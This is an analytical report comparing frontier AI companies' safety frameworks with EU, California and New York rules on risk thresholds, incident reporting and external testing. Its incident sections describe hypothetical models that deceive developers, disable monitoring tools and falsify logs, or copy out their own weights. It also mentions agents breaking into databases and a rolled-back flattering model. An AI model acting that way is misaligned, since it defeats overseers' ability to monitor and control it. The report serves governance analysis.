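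Anthropic must explain in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then make the final decision based on that report. The policy sets no level of risk at which they must say no. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on.

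Anthropic argued in 2024 that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or set off alarms too easily, and that its most accurate tests change often. This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a weaker reason not to set a maximum acceptable risk, because a company can change how it measures risk without changing how much risk it will accept.

### Rivals' safeguards and the benefits of open release

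All three companies use fixed baselines for their biological thresholds so that other AI models don't distort them. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might appear to add little to the one before, and a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any step crossing a threshold.

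Google DeepMind considers competitors again at the next stage, where it may count their weaker safeguards in favour of releasing its own model. Similarly, it can accept less than its recommended level of security for a model's weights if that level matches what others apply to similar models.

The argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, keeping a second one off the market prevents little harm. But every developer can use the same argument, which lets the company with the weakest safeguards set the standard for all of them. A second unsafe model may also add harm, since someone who fails to get help from the first can try the second.

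Commitment 4 neither permits nor forbids such comparisons. Signatories must judge the risks "stemming from the model", which Google could interpret as the harm its model adds to what would have happened anyway. A regulator could answer that a risk still stems from a model even if another model poses the same risk. The Code lists studies of other models' capabilities among the information a company may gather, so the AI Office can't object to Google merely looking at its competitors' models.

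Elsewhere, the Code is more specific about comparisons and stricter than Google. A signatory may do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Future of Life Institute's copy of the text lists the conditions in an appendix. The reference model must have had a full assessment or have come onto the market before the Code was published. The signatory must know its design and safeguards well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. These conditions would normally rule out a competitor's poorly protected model, which is the kind of model that makes Google's test easier to pass.

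The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Securing such a model would do little good, since a thief could get a better one for free. Google's clause goes further by covering models of similar capability whose weights are still secret.

Under a further exception for open release, Google may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Commitment 4 doesn't include benefits in the decision, which depends only on whether the risks are acceptable. Google must still find the risk of misuse acceptable before an external release, which limits the exception. Google notes that people with access to the weights may be able to remove a model's safeguards, so it would struggle to show that the risk is acceptable for a model at a critical level, unless a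 competitor had already released something similar.

Anthropic also allows itself to cite what competitors do when justifying a risk, but attaches conditions. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison played a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. A lead over competitors can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic had a model capable of automating AI research and clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would delay further work until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

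OpenAI's published compliance framework makes no allowance for rivals, although Anterola and colleagues point out that its voluntary policy does, through the idea of "marginal risk".

### One biological-weapons model under three frameworks

Suppose a company's new model could give someone with a basic science degree real help in making a known biological weapon. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests and added filters. A competitor already offers a model with similar abilities and much weaker safeguards.

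At OpenAI, the model would probably reach Tier 2. OpenAI's past practice suggests that it would treat the model as Tier 2 even if the tests were unclear. OpenAI, advised by its internal Safety Advisory Group, would then judge whether the refusals and filters had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If they had, it could release the model and would document its reasons. Nothing in the published framework would let it use the competitor's model to justify weak filters.

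Google would have to judge how much harm the help could cause. If it expected additional harm on a severe scale, the model would be at the critical level and need a safety case, with a recommendation to protect the weights against well-resourced criminals and insiders. If it expected only significant harm, the model would be at the tracked level, where neither the safety case nor that recommendation applies. At either level, Google would assess the residual risk before release and could count the competitor's weak safeguards in its own favour.

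Anthropic would probably place the model above its threshold for known weapons if the model also helped with deployment and the weapon could do catastrophic damage. It has promised to keep at least its current protections for such models. It would analyse the remaining risk in a Risk Report or a separate publication on the model. It expects to be able to argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but doesn't guarantee this. As a signatory to the Code, it would also have to find the risk acceptable, whatever the model's benefits.

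All three companies would therefore notice the danger and could release the model with safeguards, but their frameworks don't specify how effective those safeguards would have to be. If determined users got past the filters once in every thousand attempts, a reader couldn't predict from any of the frameworks whether the company would release the model.

### Criticism of vague thresholds

Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Because companies often rely on private tests, outsiders can't easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold or compare one company's rules with another's. A company can then loosen its rules while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, which pressures those competitors to loosen theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks differ in how they define tiers and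 how large a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google's cyber threshold depends on how much expected harm the model's help would add. A model that could automate attacks on well-defended companies might immediately reach OpenAI's High level. Google could decide that better automated defences would keep the harm added by the same model below a severe scale, and both companies would be following their own rules.

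As a remedy, Anterola and colleagues propose converting such thresholds into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (N) by the chance of success (P) and the average harm of a successful attack (h):

Expected harm = N × P × h

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $90 million, so the model adds $70 million. The researchers then adjust the $90 million estimate for how the company releases the model. Restricted access lowers it, while open weights can raise it.

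With a common formula, a regulator could set the same minimum for every company and ask each to defend its estimates. The estimates are the weak point of this approach. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber model as assumptions chosen for illustration, and they find too little evidence to propose any numerical threshold for biological weapons. Some of the vagueness in company frameworks therefore reflects a lack of knowledge, but a company could still publish the test scores it fixes in advance and explain how it chose them.

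### xAI's numerical limits

xAI has done more than most of its competitors to put numbers in public. METR names it and Magic as the two companies whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's August 2025 framework sets a limit for biological and chemical risks, under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, the model's rate of dishonesty must stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as its belief.

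These limits are measurable, as the Code requires, but neither measures a capability. The first shows how well a model's safeguards work on a set of questions, and the second shows how the model tends to behave. The Code lets signatories include such tendencies in a tier only in addition to capabilities. A weak model that lied constantly would fail xAI's test for loss of control, while a far more powerful model that lied 49% of the time would pass, even though it would be much harder to control.

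The 50% figure is also hard to defend as a safety standard, because a company wouldn't normally trust an employee who lied in almost half of all difficult situations. xAI could improve a model's score by training it on questions similar to those in the test, without making it more honest in situations the test doesn't cover.

Still, even a poor numerical limit makes a violation easier to recognise than a careful description does. If xAI measured a rate of 60% and released the model anyway, anyone who saw the score would know that the company had exceeded its limit. OpenAI and Google could defend an equally doubtful release as a matter of judgement. A numerical limit would also make a breach of SB 53 easier to prove, so companies have a reason to avoid numbers.

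## Serious incidents and their reporting

The EU, California and New York all expect developers to report certain kinds of harm to the authorities, but they define the harm differently and set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. OpenAI's compliance framework covers all three sets of rules in one section, under California's term "critical safety incident". Google's framework has no reporting procedure, and Anthropic has described its procedure only in general terms.

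### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The Code's glossary has no entry for "serious incident", because it relies on the AI Act for any term that the Act defines. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
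- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets deadlines for all of these and adds another category, serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, in which an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage.

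The Code sets no minimum number of victims for a serious incident, and it also counts serious mental harm. A signatory has to report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed. If a teenager became seriously ill after months of conversations with a chatbot, the developer could have to report that one case to the AI Office.

Signatories are also expected to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other developers how to report problems. The drafters explain that evidence is often scattered and may be overwritten by the time a company hears of the harm, so companies have to start keeping records before then. The drafters also say that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

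A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, does not need its own report. It may still have to be included in a later report if it is part of a pattern connected with an actual incident.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
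2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

California's law, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, has the same four types of incident, but the amount of harm required varies widely between them. For the first, one injured person is enough. The second requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, the third again requires only one injured person, and the fourth requires no harm.

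The American definition is much narrower than the European one, except for its fourth type. Suppose a model disables a monitoring tool inside the company and falsifies the logs to hide it. Nobody is hurt, and an engineer notices the next morning. Both states could require a report if the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Under the Code, it would probably be a near miss rather than a serious incident, unless it also amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that applied only the EU definition could therefore overlook an incident that it had to report in California.

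### Deadlines and recipients

| Rules | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| The Code | Death | 10 days | As above |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | As above |
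| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

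*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (April 2026) describes the New York and California laws as having "substantially identical text", which is fair for the definitions but not the deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists New York's 72-hour rule among the marked differences between the two laws.

The reporting deadlines also start running at different moments. Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. A developer in New York therefore can't gain time by delaying its legal analysis. California's wording leaves more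 room to argue that a developer hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has classified it as one.

A company's first report under the EU Code must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a template for these reports that the Commission published in 2025.

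The two states ask for far less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but neither state requires them to.

A company also can't submit a European report in place of an American one. Each state may designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, but neither law extends this to foreign rules. A company subject to the EU's rules and both states' laws will therefore have to report the same incident three times.

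### What the companies' frameworks include

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none, though the companies did have related practices. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, and that it had rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published accounts of misuse they had stopped. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. But the companies could still choose what to disclose, and none of these practices set a deadline for telling a public authority about harm.

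OpenAI's incident section is therefore better evidence of legal influence than its risk tiers, which had clear precedents in its older policy. The influence seems to come mainly from the American state laws, which require a large developer's framework to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". OpenAI's heading is "Critical safety incident identification and response". METR interprets the Code as not requiring such a section, although it included one on readiness for serious incidents in its example.

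OpenAI's framework does use the European term "serious incident" elsewhere. OpenAI lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the evidence it may use to assess risk, and a serious incident can lead it to update a Model Report. It doesn't define either term or explain how they differ.

OpenAI handles incidents under an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it qualifies as an "AI safety incident" and how severe it is. Response teams then contain the problem and look for its root cause. OpenAI also analyses whether any law requires a report and promises to send one "within the required deadlines", but it doesn't state the deadlines.

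OpenAI says the plan is broad and uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", but the framework doesn't include those definitions. A separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan may also cover some reportable events, and the two plans could overlap in cases where the EU allows only two or five days to report.

Google's framework mentions incidents only as an input to its monitoring of models. It also says that Google aims to inform governments about certain dangerous models, but this aim predates the Code and depends on what a model could do rather than on harm that has occurred. As a signatory, Google has to report serious incidents, so it presumably has an unpublished procedure for doing so. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to describe in detail, in their published frameworks, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which version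 3.1 of Google's framework doesn't do.

Anthropic says that its compliance framework covers how it responds to safety incidents, but its announcement uses neither law's term and gives no deadlines. Employees can report incidents involving potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services through an internal emergency alerting and response system. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal uses the American term, recommending that developers report "Critical Safety Incidents" to the government soon after they occur. That recommendation is meant for legislators and doesn't establish how Anthropic would classify a European incident.

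### Theft of model weights with no injury

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, when all three sets of rules will be in force, a developer finds that a hacker has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

Under the Code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has to send its first report to the AI Office and any competent national authority by 6 March. A developer might argue that it doesn't have to report, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident, which prevails over the Code's wording in a conflict, doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. That argument would be harder for a signatory to make than for Meta, which didn't sign, because signatories have specifically committed to reporting stolen weights.

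Neither California nor New York requires a report, since the theft has caused no death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't require one either, even if the thieves are known to be dangerous, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If the developer learned on 10 May that someone had been injured as a result of the theft, it would have to report to New York by 13 May and to California by 25 May.

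The result might change if the model had copied itself out. If it had deceived the developer to do so, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, both states would require a report even if no one was injured. The EU deadline would still be five days.

The two states require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but might not learn that the protection had failed until somebody was hurt. This is an odd gap in the state laws, because stolen weights are hard to recover and the thief can remove the model's safeguards.

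### A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital

Suppose criminals use the company's model to find a weakness in a Belgian hospital's network and to write the software that locks its computers. The hospital cancels operations and diverts ambulances. On 1 March the police show the company that the criminals used its model in the attack.

The EU deadline depends on how bad the damage is. If the disruption of a critical hospital is serious and irreversible, the company must report by 3 March. If the hospital can restore its systems from backups, the disruption may not be irreversible, but the company would still have to report a serious cyberattack by 6 March. If a patient died because an ambulance had to drive further, the ten-day limit for deaths would also apply, though the company should already have filed its first report by then. A cautious company would report within two days, because it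 probably won't know by 3 March whether the disruption is irreversible.

In California and New York, the developer probably doesn't have to report the attack, even if several patients die. The criminals didn't steal the weights, the developer didn't lose control of its model, and the model didn't deceive the developer. The only other ground for reporting is that a catastrophic risk materialised, but the casualties are well below the threshold of 50. That ground also requires the model to have carried out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and here people were directing it.

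If an AI agent had run the whole attack unsupervised and 60 patients had died, the company would have to notify New York's new office within 72 hours and California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If patients were still in danger, it would have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. If the agent had escaped its developer's control before attacking, the incident would be reportable in both states even if only one patient had been injured.

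### Does one broad process amount to convergence?

OpenAI's broad internal definition makes sense for the people who first notice a problem, because they can report it and leave the legal questions to someone else. An engineer who sees a model behaving strangely shouldn't have to know whether Belgian hospitals are critical infrastructure or what counts as extortion in California. Much of the evidence is also the same for every regulator: what happened, when, which model was involved and who was harmed.

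But this brings OpenAI's procedures together without setting a common definition. Its lawyers still have to classify each event separately for each authority, and the framework doesn't explain how they would decide the hospital case. OpenAI also writes that it will gather information for a report "from the investigation and remediation phase". If staff took that literally and finished the investigation before considering whether to report, they could easily miss the EU's two-day deadline or New York's three-day one.

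A company could instead publish the strictest deadline for each type of event, such as two days for any attack on a hospital and five for any theft of weights. It would begin the legal analysis as soon as it had a reasonable suspicion. It would still send separate reports, but readers could check that its process was fast enough. OpenAI may well have such a schedule in its internal plan. In public, it has adopted California's heading and promised in general terms to obey whichever law applies.

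Companies won't get much help from rules elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compiled 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 of which recorded that no such provision existed.

### What became public in 2026

Individual reports to California and New York are exempt from the states' public records laws, and the AI Office treats what signatories send it as confidential, so the public will mostly have to rely on official summaries. California's first anonymised report is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the web page where California's report should appear, listed no reports.

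The best-known incidents of 2026, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, became public through news reports. If the Act covers these cases, the Code required the companies to report any serious cyberattack among them within five days. Yet in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been. Either the companies' reports hadn't answered that question, or the Commission wanted to check the answers.

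California's summary may leave out such cases. An agent that breaks into a database and does $10 million of damage falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, so its developer has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer or caused an injury after escaping control. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) cite models' unauthorised access to external databases as evidence that once hypothetical risks have become real. They argue that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

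## External assessment

The Code requires independent outsiders to test a model before its release. OpenAI and Google promise much less in their published frameworks. Anthropic doesn't firmly promise outside testing either, but its voluntary policy provides for an outside review of its risk reports and a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures.

### Tests, reviews and audits

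People use "external assessment" for at least three activities. In a model evaluation, outsiders test the model, for example by trying to make it plan a cyberattack. In a report review, they read the company's account of its risks and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a compliance audit, they check whether the company did what its framework says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such audits and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to them.

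A company can do well in one kind of external assessment and badly in another. If it promises to test every new model on 50 hacking tasks and does so, an auditor would find nothing wrong. A reviewer might still object that the tasks are too easy to show that the model is safe, and an evaluator with better tools might get the model to break into a well-defended network.

### The Code's rule

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The external tests are part of the full risk assessment that a company must complete before putting a model on the market.

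To qualify under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk being assessed, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify whether an ordinary fee makes an evaluator financially dependent. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not count as independent, but a rule against any payment would exclude many of the few organisations able to do the work.

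The company has to give outside assessors adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. That last version is important because a model trained to decline questions about pathogens may score badly on a biology test even if it could answer every question.

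The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also forbids companies from storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission.

External evaluators can't veto a release. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it must explain in its Model Report whether and how the evaluators' input affected that decision. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators and attach any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. A company that ignored a highly critical evaluation would therefore have to justify that to the AI Office, but not necessarily to the public.

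After a model's release, Measure 3.5, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, separately requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish the criteria by which they choose among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

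The Code is much less demanding about report reviews and compliance audits. Each signatory sends its Model Reports to the AI Office but doesn't have to have them independently reviewed. In the yearly review of its framework, the signatory checks its own adherence, records any failures and plans how to prevent more. Its board should receive internal assurance that the process is adequate, and external assurance only "as appropriate".

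### Two ways out of the rule

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. To qualify, the model must not raise any materially different risk scenario or score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that would make the model materially more dangerous.

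Suppose a company develops a large model that outperforms all its earlier ones and a smaller, cheaper model that performs slightly worse than last year's best. The small model could qualify for the exception, but the large one almost certainly couldn't. This seems a sensible way to use scarce evaluators. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

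The other exception applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A company that holds such a call and then gives its evaluators 20 business days will need at least eight weeks. It can't reasonably start searching two weeks before a planned release and then claim that no evaluators were available. The case is harder when a company searches properly but finds only one suitable organisation, which is fully booked. The Code lets that company go ahead with a wider safety margin, but doesn't specify how much wider.

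Either way, the company must justify using the exception to the AI Office in the Model Report, but outsiders may never learn that it did so.

### Should outside testing be mandatory?

The Code has called for external assessment since its first draft, which asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. That draft named the AI Office and third parties as possible testers. In the final appendix, the AI Office only offers support to smaller companies that struggle to comply.

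The legal objection to including outside testing in the Code is that it goes beyond the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, but its four duties don't include outside testing. If a company can satisfy the Act with thorough internal tests, a code meant for demonstrating compliance arguably shouldn't require more.

Signing the Code is voluntary, which weakens this objection. Meta did not sign, and can try to persuade the AI Office that its own tests are good enough. A signatory accepts a more specific duty in return for more legal certainty. The Act's vagueness is also a disadvantage for the companies, since a regulator could reasonably doubt that a company has assessed a risk properly if only its own employees have examined it.

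The main argument for outside testing is that a developer has strong commercial reasons to find its own model safe. Most of Anthropic's Risk Reports do not require independent review, and Williams and Freund write that, for now, the company "will effectively be grading its own homework".

A more serious objection is that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) makes this point and adds that assessors design their studies inconsistently because they lack technical standards. The forum represents developers, who would have to pay for and wait for these assessments, but the Code's drafters evidently took the problem seriously too, since they included an exception for it.

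The shortage is partly circular, because organisations won't hire and train evaluators without customers, and companies cite the lack of such organisations as a reason not to commit. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help by promising to work with new reviewers, which would show them that there is demand. The Code's rule similarly signals demand for model evaluations, although each use of the exception weakens that signal.

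### "May solicit" and "as needed"

OpenAI's compliance framework has a section on outside experts, but it is one paragraph long and begins "We may solicit and obtain input". This input may include independent evaluations, attempts to break the safeguards of a model that is near a new risk tier, or opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among the evidence it considers when deciding whether a model has reached a tier. OpenAI doesn't commit to obtaining any of this before a release.

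OpenAI also doesn't mention the Code's exceptions to outside testing. This is odd, because OpenAI cites one of them, the "similarly safe or safer" category, in its rules for updating Model Reports.

OpenAI is much firmer about external assessment of its security. It says that internal and external assessments, including recognised security audits and certification, validate its controls. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also required independent security audits for models with High capability. These audits can confirm that OpenAI protects its model weights, but they don't assess what the models can do. One likely reason OpenAI is firmer on security is that information security has established standards and an industry of auditors, while tests for dangerous AI capabilities have neither.

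OpenAI assesses its framework itself each year. If it finds that it has broken its EU commitments, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. This is close to what the Code requires, since the Code doesn't make signatories bring in an auditor for this assessment.

Google's framework is vaguer still, stating that the company may engage outsiders "as needed". The GovAI post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises it for not explaining when or how Google would involve them, what role they would have, or what information they would receive. The wording allows anything from months of outside testing for every model to no outside involvement.

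### Anthropic's reviews

Anthropic says in its voluntary policy that Risk Reports will include evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". The policy is therefore about as loose on testing the model itself as OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. Anthropic makes more specific promises about report reviews and compliance audits.

Anthropic wants to work towards regular, public reviews of its Risk Reports but calls the practice an experiment. It commits to a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the public version omits that much.

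The redaction condition may matter less than it seems. Elsewhere in the policy, in its plans for models above the same threshold, Anthropic says its Risk Reports will be subject to outside review and doesn't mention redactions. If Anthropic follows that passage, every report on such a model will have an outside reviewer. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

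Anthropic's rules on reviewers' independence are stricter than the Code's in some respects. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. They would see nearly everything in the report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and could publish their disagreements.

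External reviewers could expose a bad decision, but for now they would usually be too late to prevent it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and trust, with a request to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust see the report.

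About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could find that Anthropic published a Risk Report late, for example, but wouldn't judge whether the report was right about the risk.

All of this is in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so the company can change it. Anthropic didn't mention outside evaluators when it announced its compliance framework. The framework should cover them in some way, since California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties, but Anthropic has not presented outside testing as one of its legal commitments.

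The following table compares the Code with what these documents promise.

| Document | Tests of the model | Review of the risk report | Audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Required before release, with two exceptions | Report goes to the AI Office; no independent reviewer required | Yearly self-assessment; outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | "May" seek them | Expert opinions possible | Yearly self-assessment; outside audits of security |
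| Google, version 3.1 | "As needed" | No specific promise | Yearly self-assessment |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "As appropriate" | Required in narrow cases or at the trust's request | Yearly outside check of procedure |

### Disclosure in two states, audits in a third

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require only disclosure of external assessment. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply with this part of either law by saying so. OpenAI's phrase "may solicit" therefore describes its position in California reasonably well, but it poorly summarizes the European duty, which requires external assessment unless an exception applies.

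Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires audits. According to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, the audits' value will depend on rules that the state had not yet written in May 2026. The site also reports that the trade group CCIA sees no credible system of auditors for the law to rely on. It says OpenAI's compliance framework matches the Illinois law, but OpenAI mentions neither Illinois nor an outside audit of its compliance in that document. To comply, OpenAI would have to add an audit to the framework or arrange one separately. If OpenAI or Google later adds such an audit to its framework, the Illinois law will be a more likely cause than the Code.

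An audit's usefulness is also limited by the standard the auditor applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or current proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That claim is too broad if it includes the EU, where signatories must determine that a model's risks are acceptable, but it identifies a real weakness in the American laws. If a company follows an undemanding framework of its own, an auditor who checks only compliance will find no violations.

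A US federal law could add its own rule on external evaluators. The three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators. It has good reason to prefer a law to a voluntary commitment, since a law would impose the same cost and delay on its competitors. Still, as a signatory to the Code, it has already accepted such an obligation in Europe.

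### California's November proposals

California may soon require more external assessment than the EU. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) presented recommendations from a state report on AI safety. These would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and the companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The Code's rule on outside evaluators mainly covers the period before release, but also gives them access afterwards.

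These are recommendations, so SB 53 still requires only disclosure. But Governor Newsom had already signed two laws that could make mandatory checks easier to introduce. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

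If California builds up a list of competent, independent assessors, a signatory to the EU Code will find it harder to tell the AI Office that it searched and found none. A registered auditor wouldn't automatically qualify under the Code, because someone who can check compliance with state law may lack expertise in biological weapons. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

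### Is this where the frameworks differ most?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' frameworks in four areas and compared the median score with what a company could reach by adopting its peers' best practices. The gap was widest in risk governance, at 55 percentage points (a median of 20% against an achievable 75%). It was 33 points for risk treatment, 31 for risk identification, and 22 for risk analysis and evaluation. The governance gap is only partial evidence about external assessment, because governance covers much more than outside checks. The scores also date from December 2025, before OpenAI's compliance framework and the latest versions of Google's and Anthropic's policies.

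The three companies have converged on very similar wording for model evaluations, but they remain well short of the Code. "May", "as needed" and "as appropriate" all leave the decision to the company. The companies differ more on reviews and audits, where only Anthropic makes specific promises, but the Code requires little in that area.

OpenAI and Google neglect some of the Code's other requirements more than outside testing. Both at least mention outsiders, but neither publishes a forecast of when it will reach its next risk tier, and Google's framework has no procedure for reporting incidents. Outside testing, however, would have been easier to promise. A forecast might reveal commercial plans, and a numerical risk limit might be impossible to justify, but a company reveals no secrets by writing that independent experts will test its models unless one of the Code's exceptions applies.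 OpenAI and Google most plausibly left this out because they want to keep control over release dates or don't want California to be able to enforce the promise.

### What the companies do in practice

Anthropic, at least, goes further in practice than the wording of its framework. The company says it has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR on additional tests of its models. The two government bodies don't depend on Anthropic for money, so they should meet the Code's definition of independence more easily than a small firm that depends on developers' fees.

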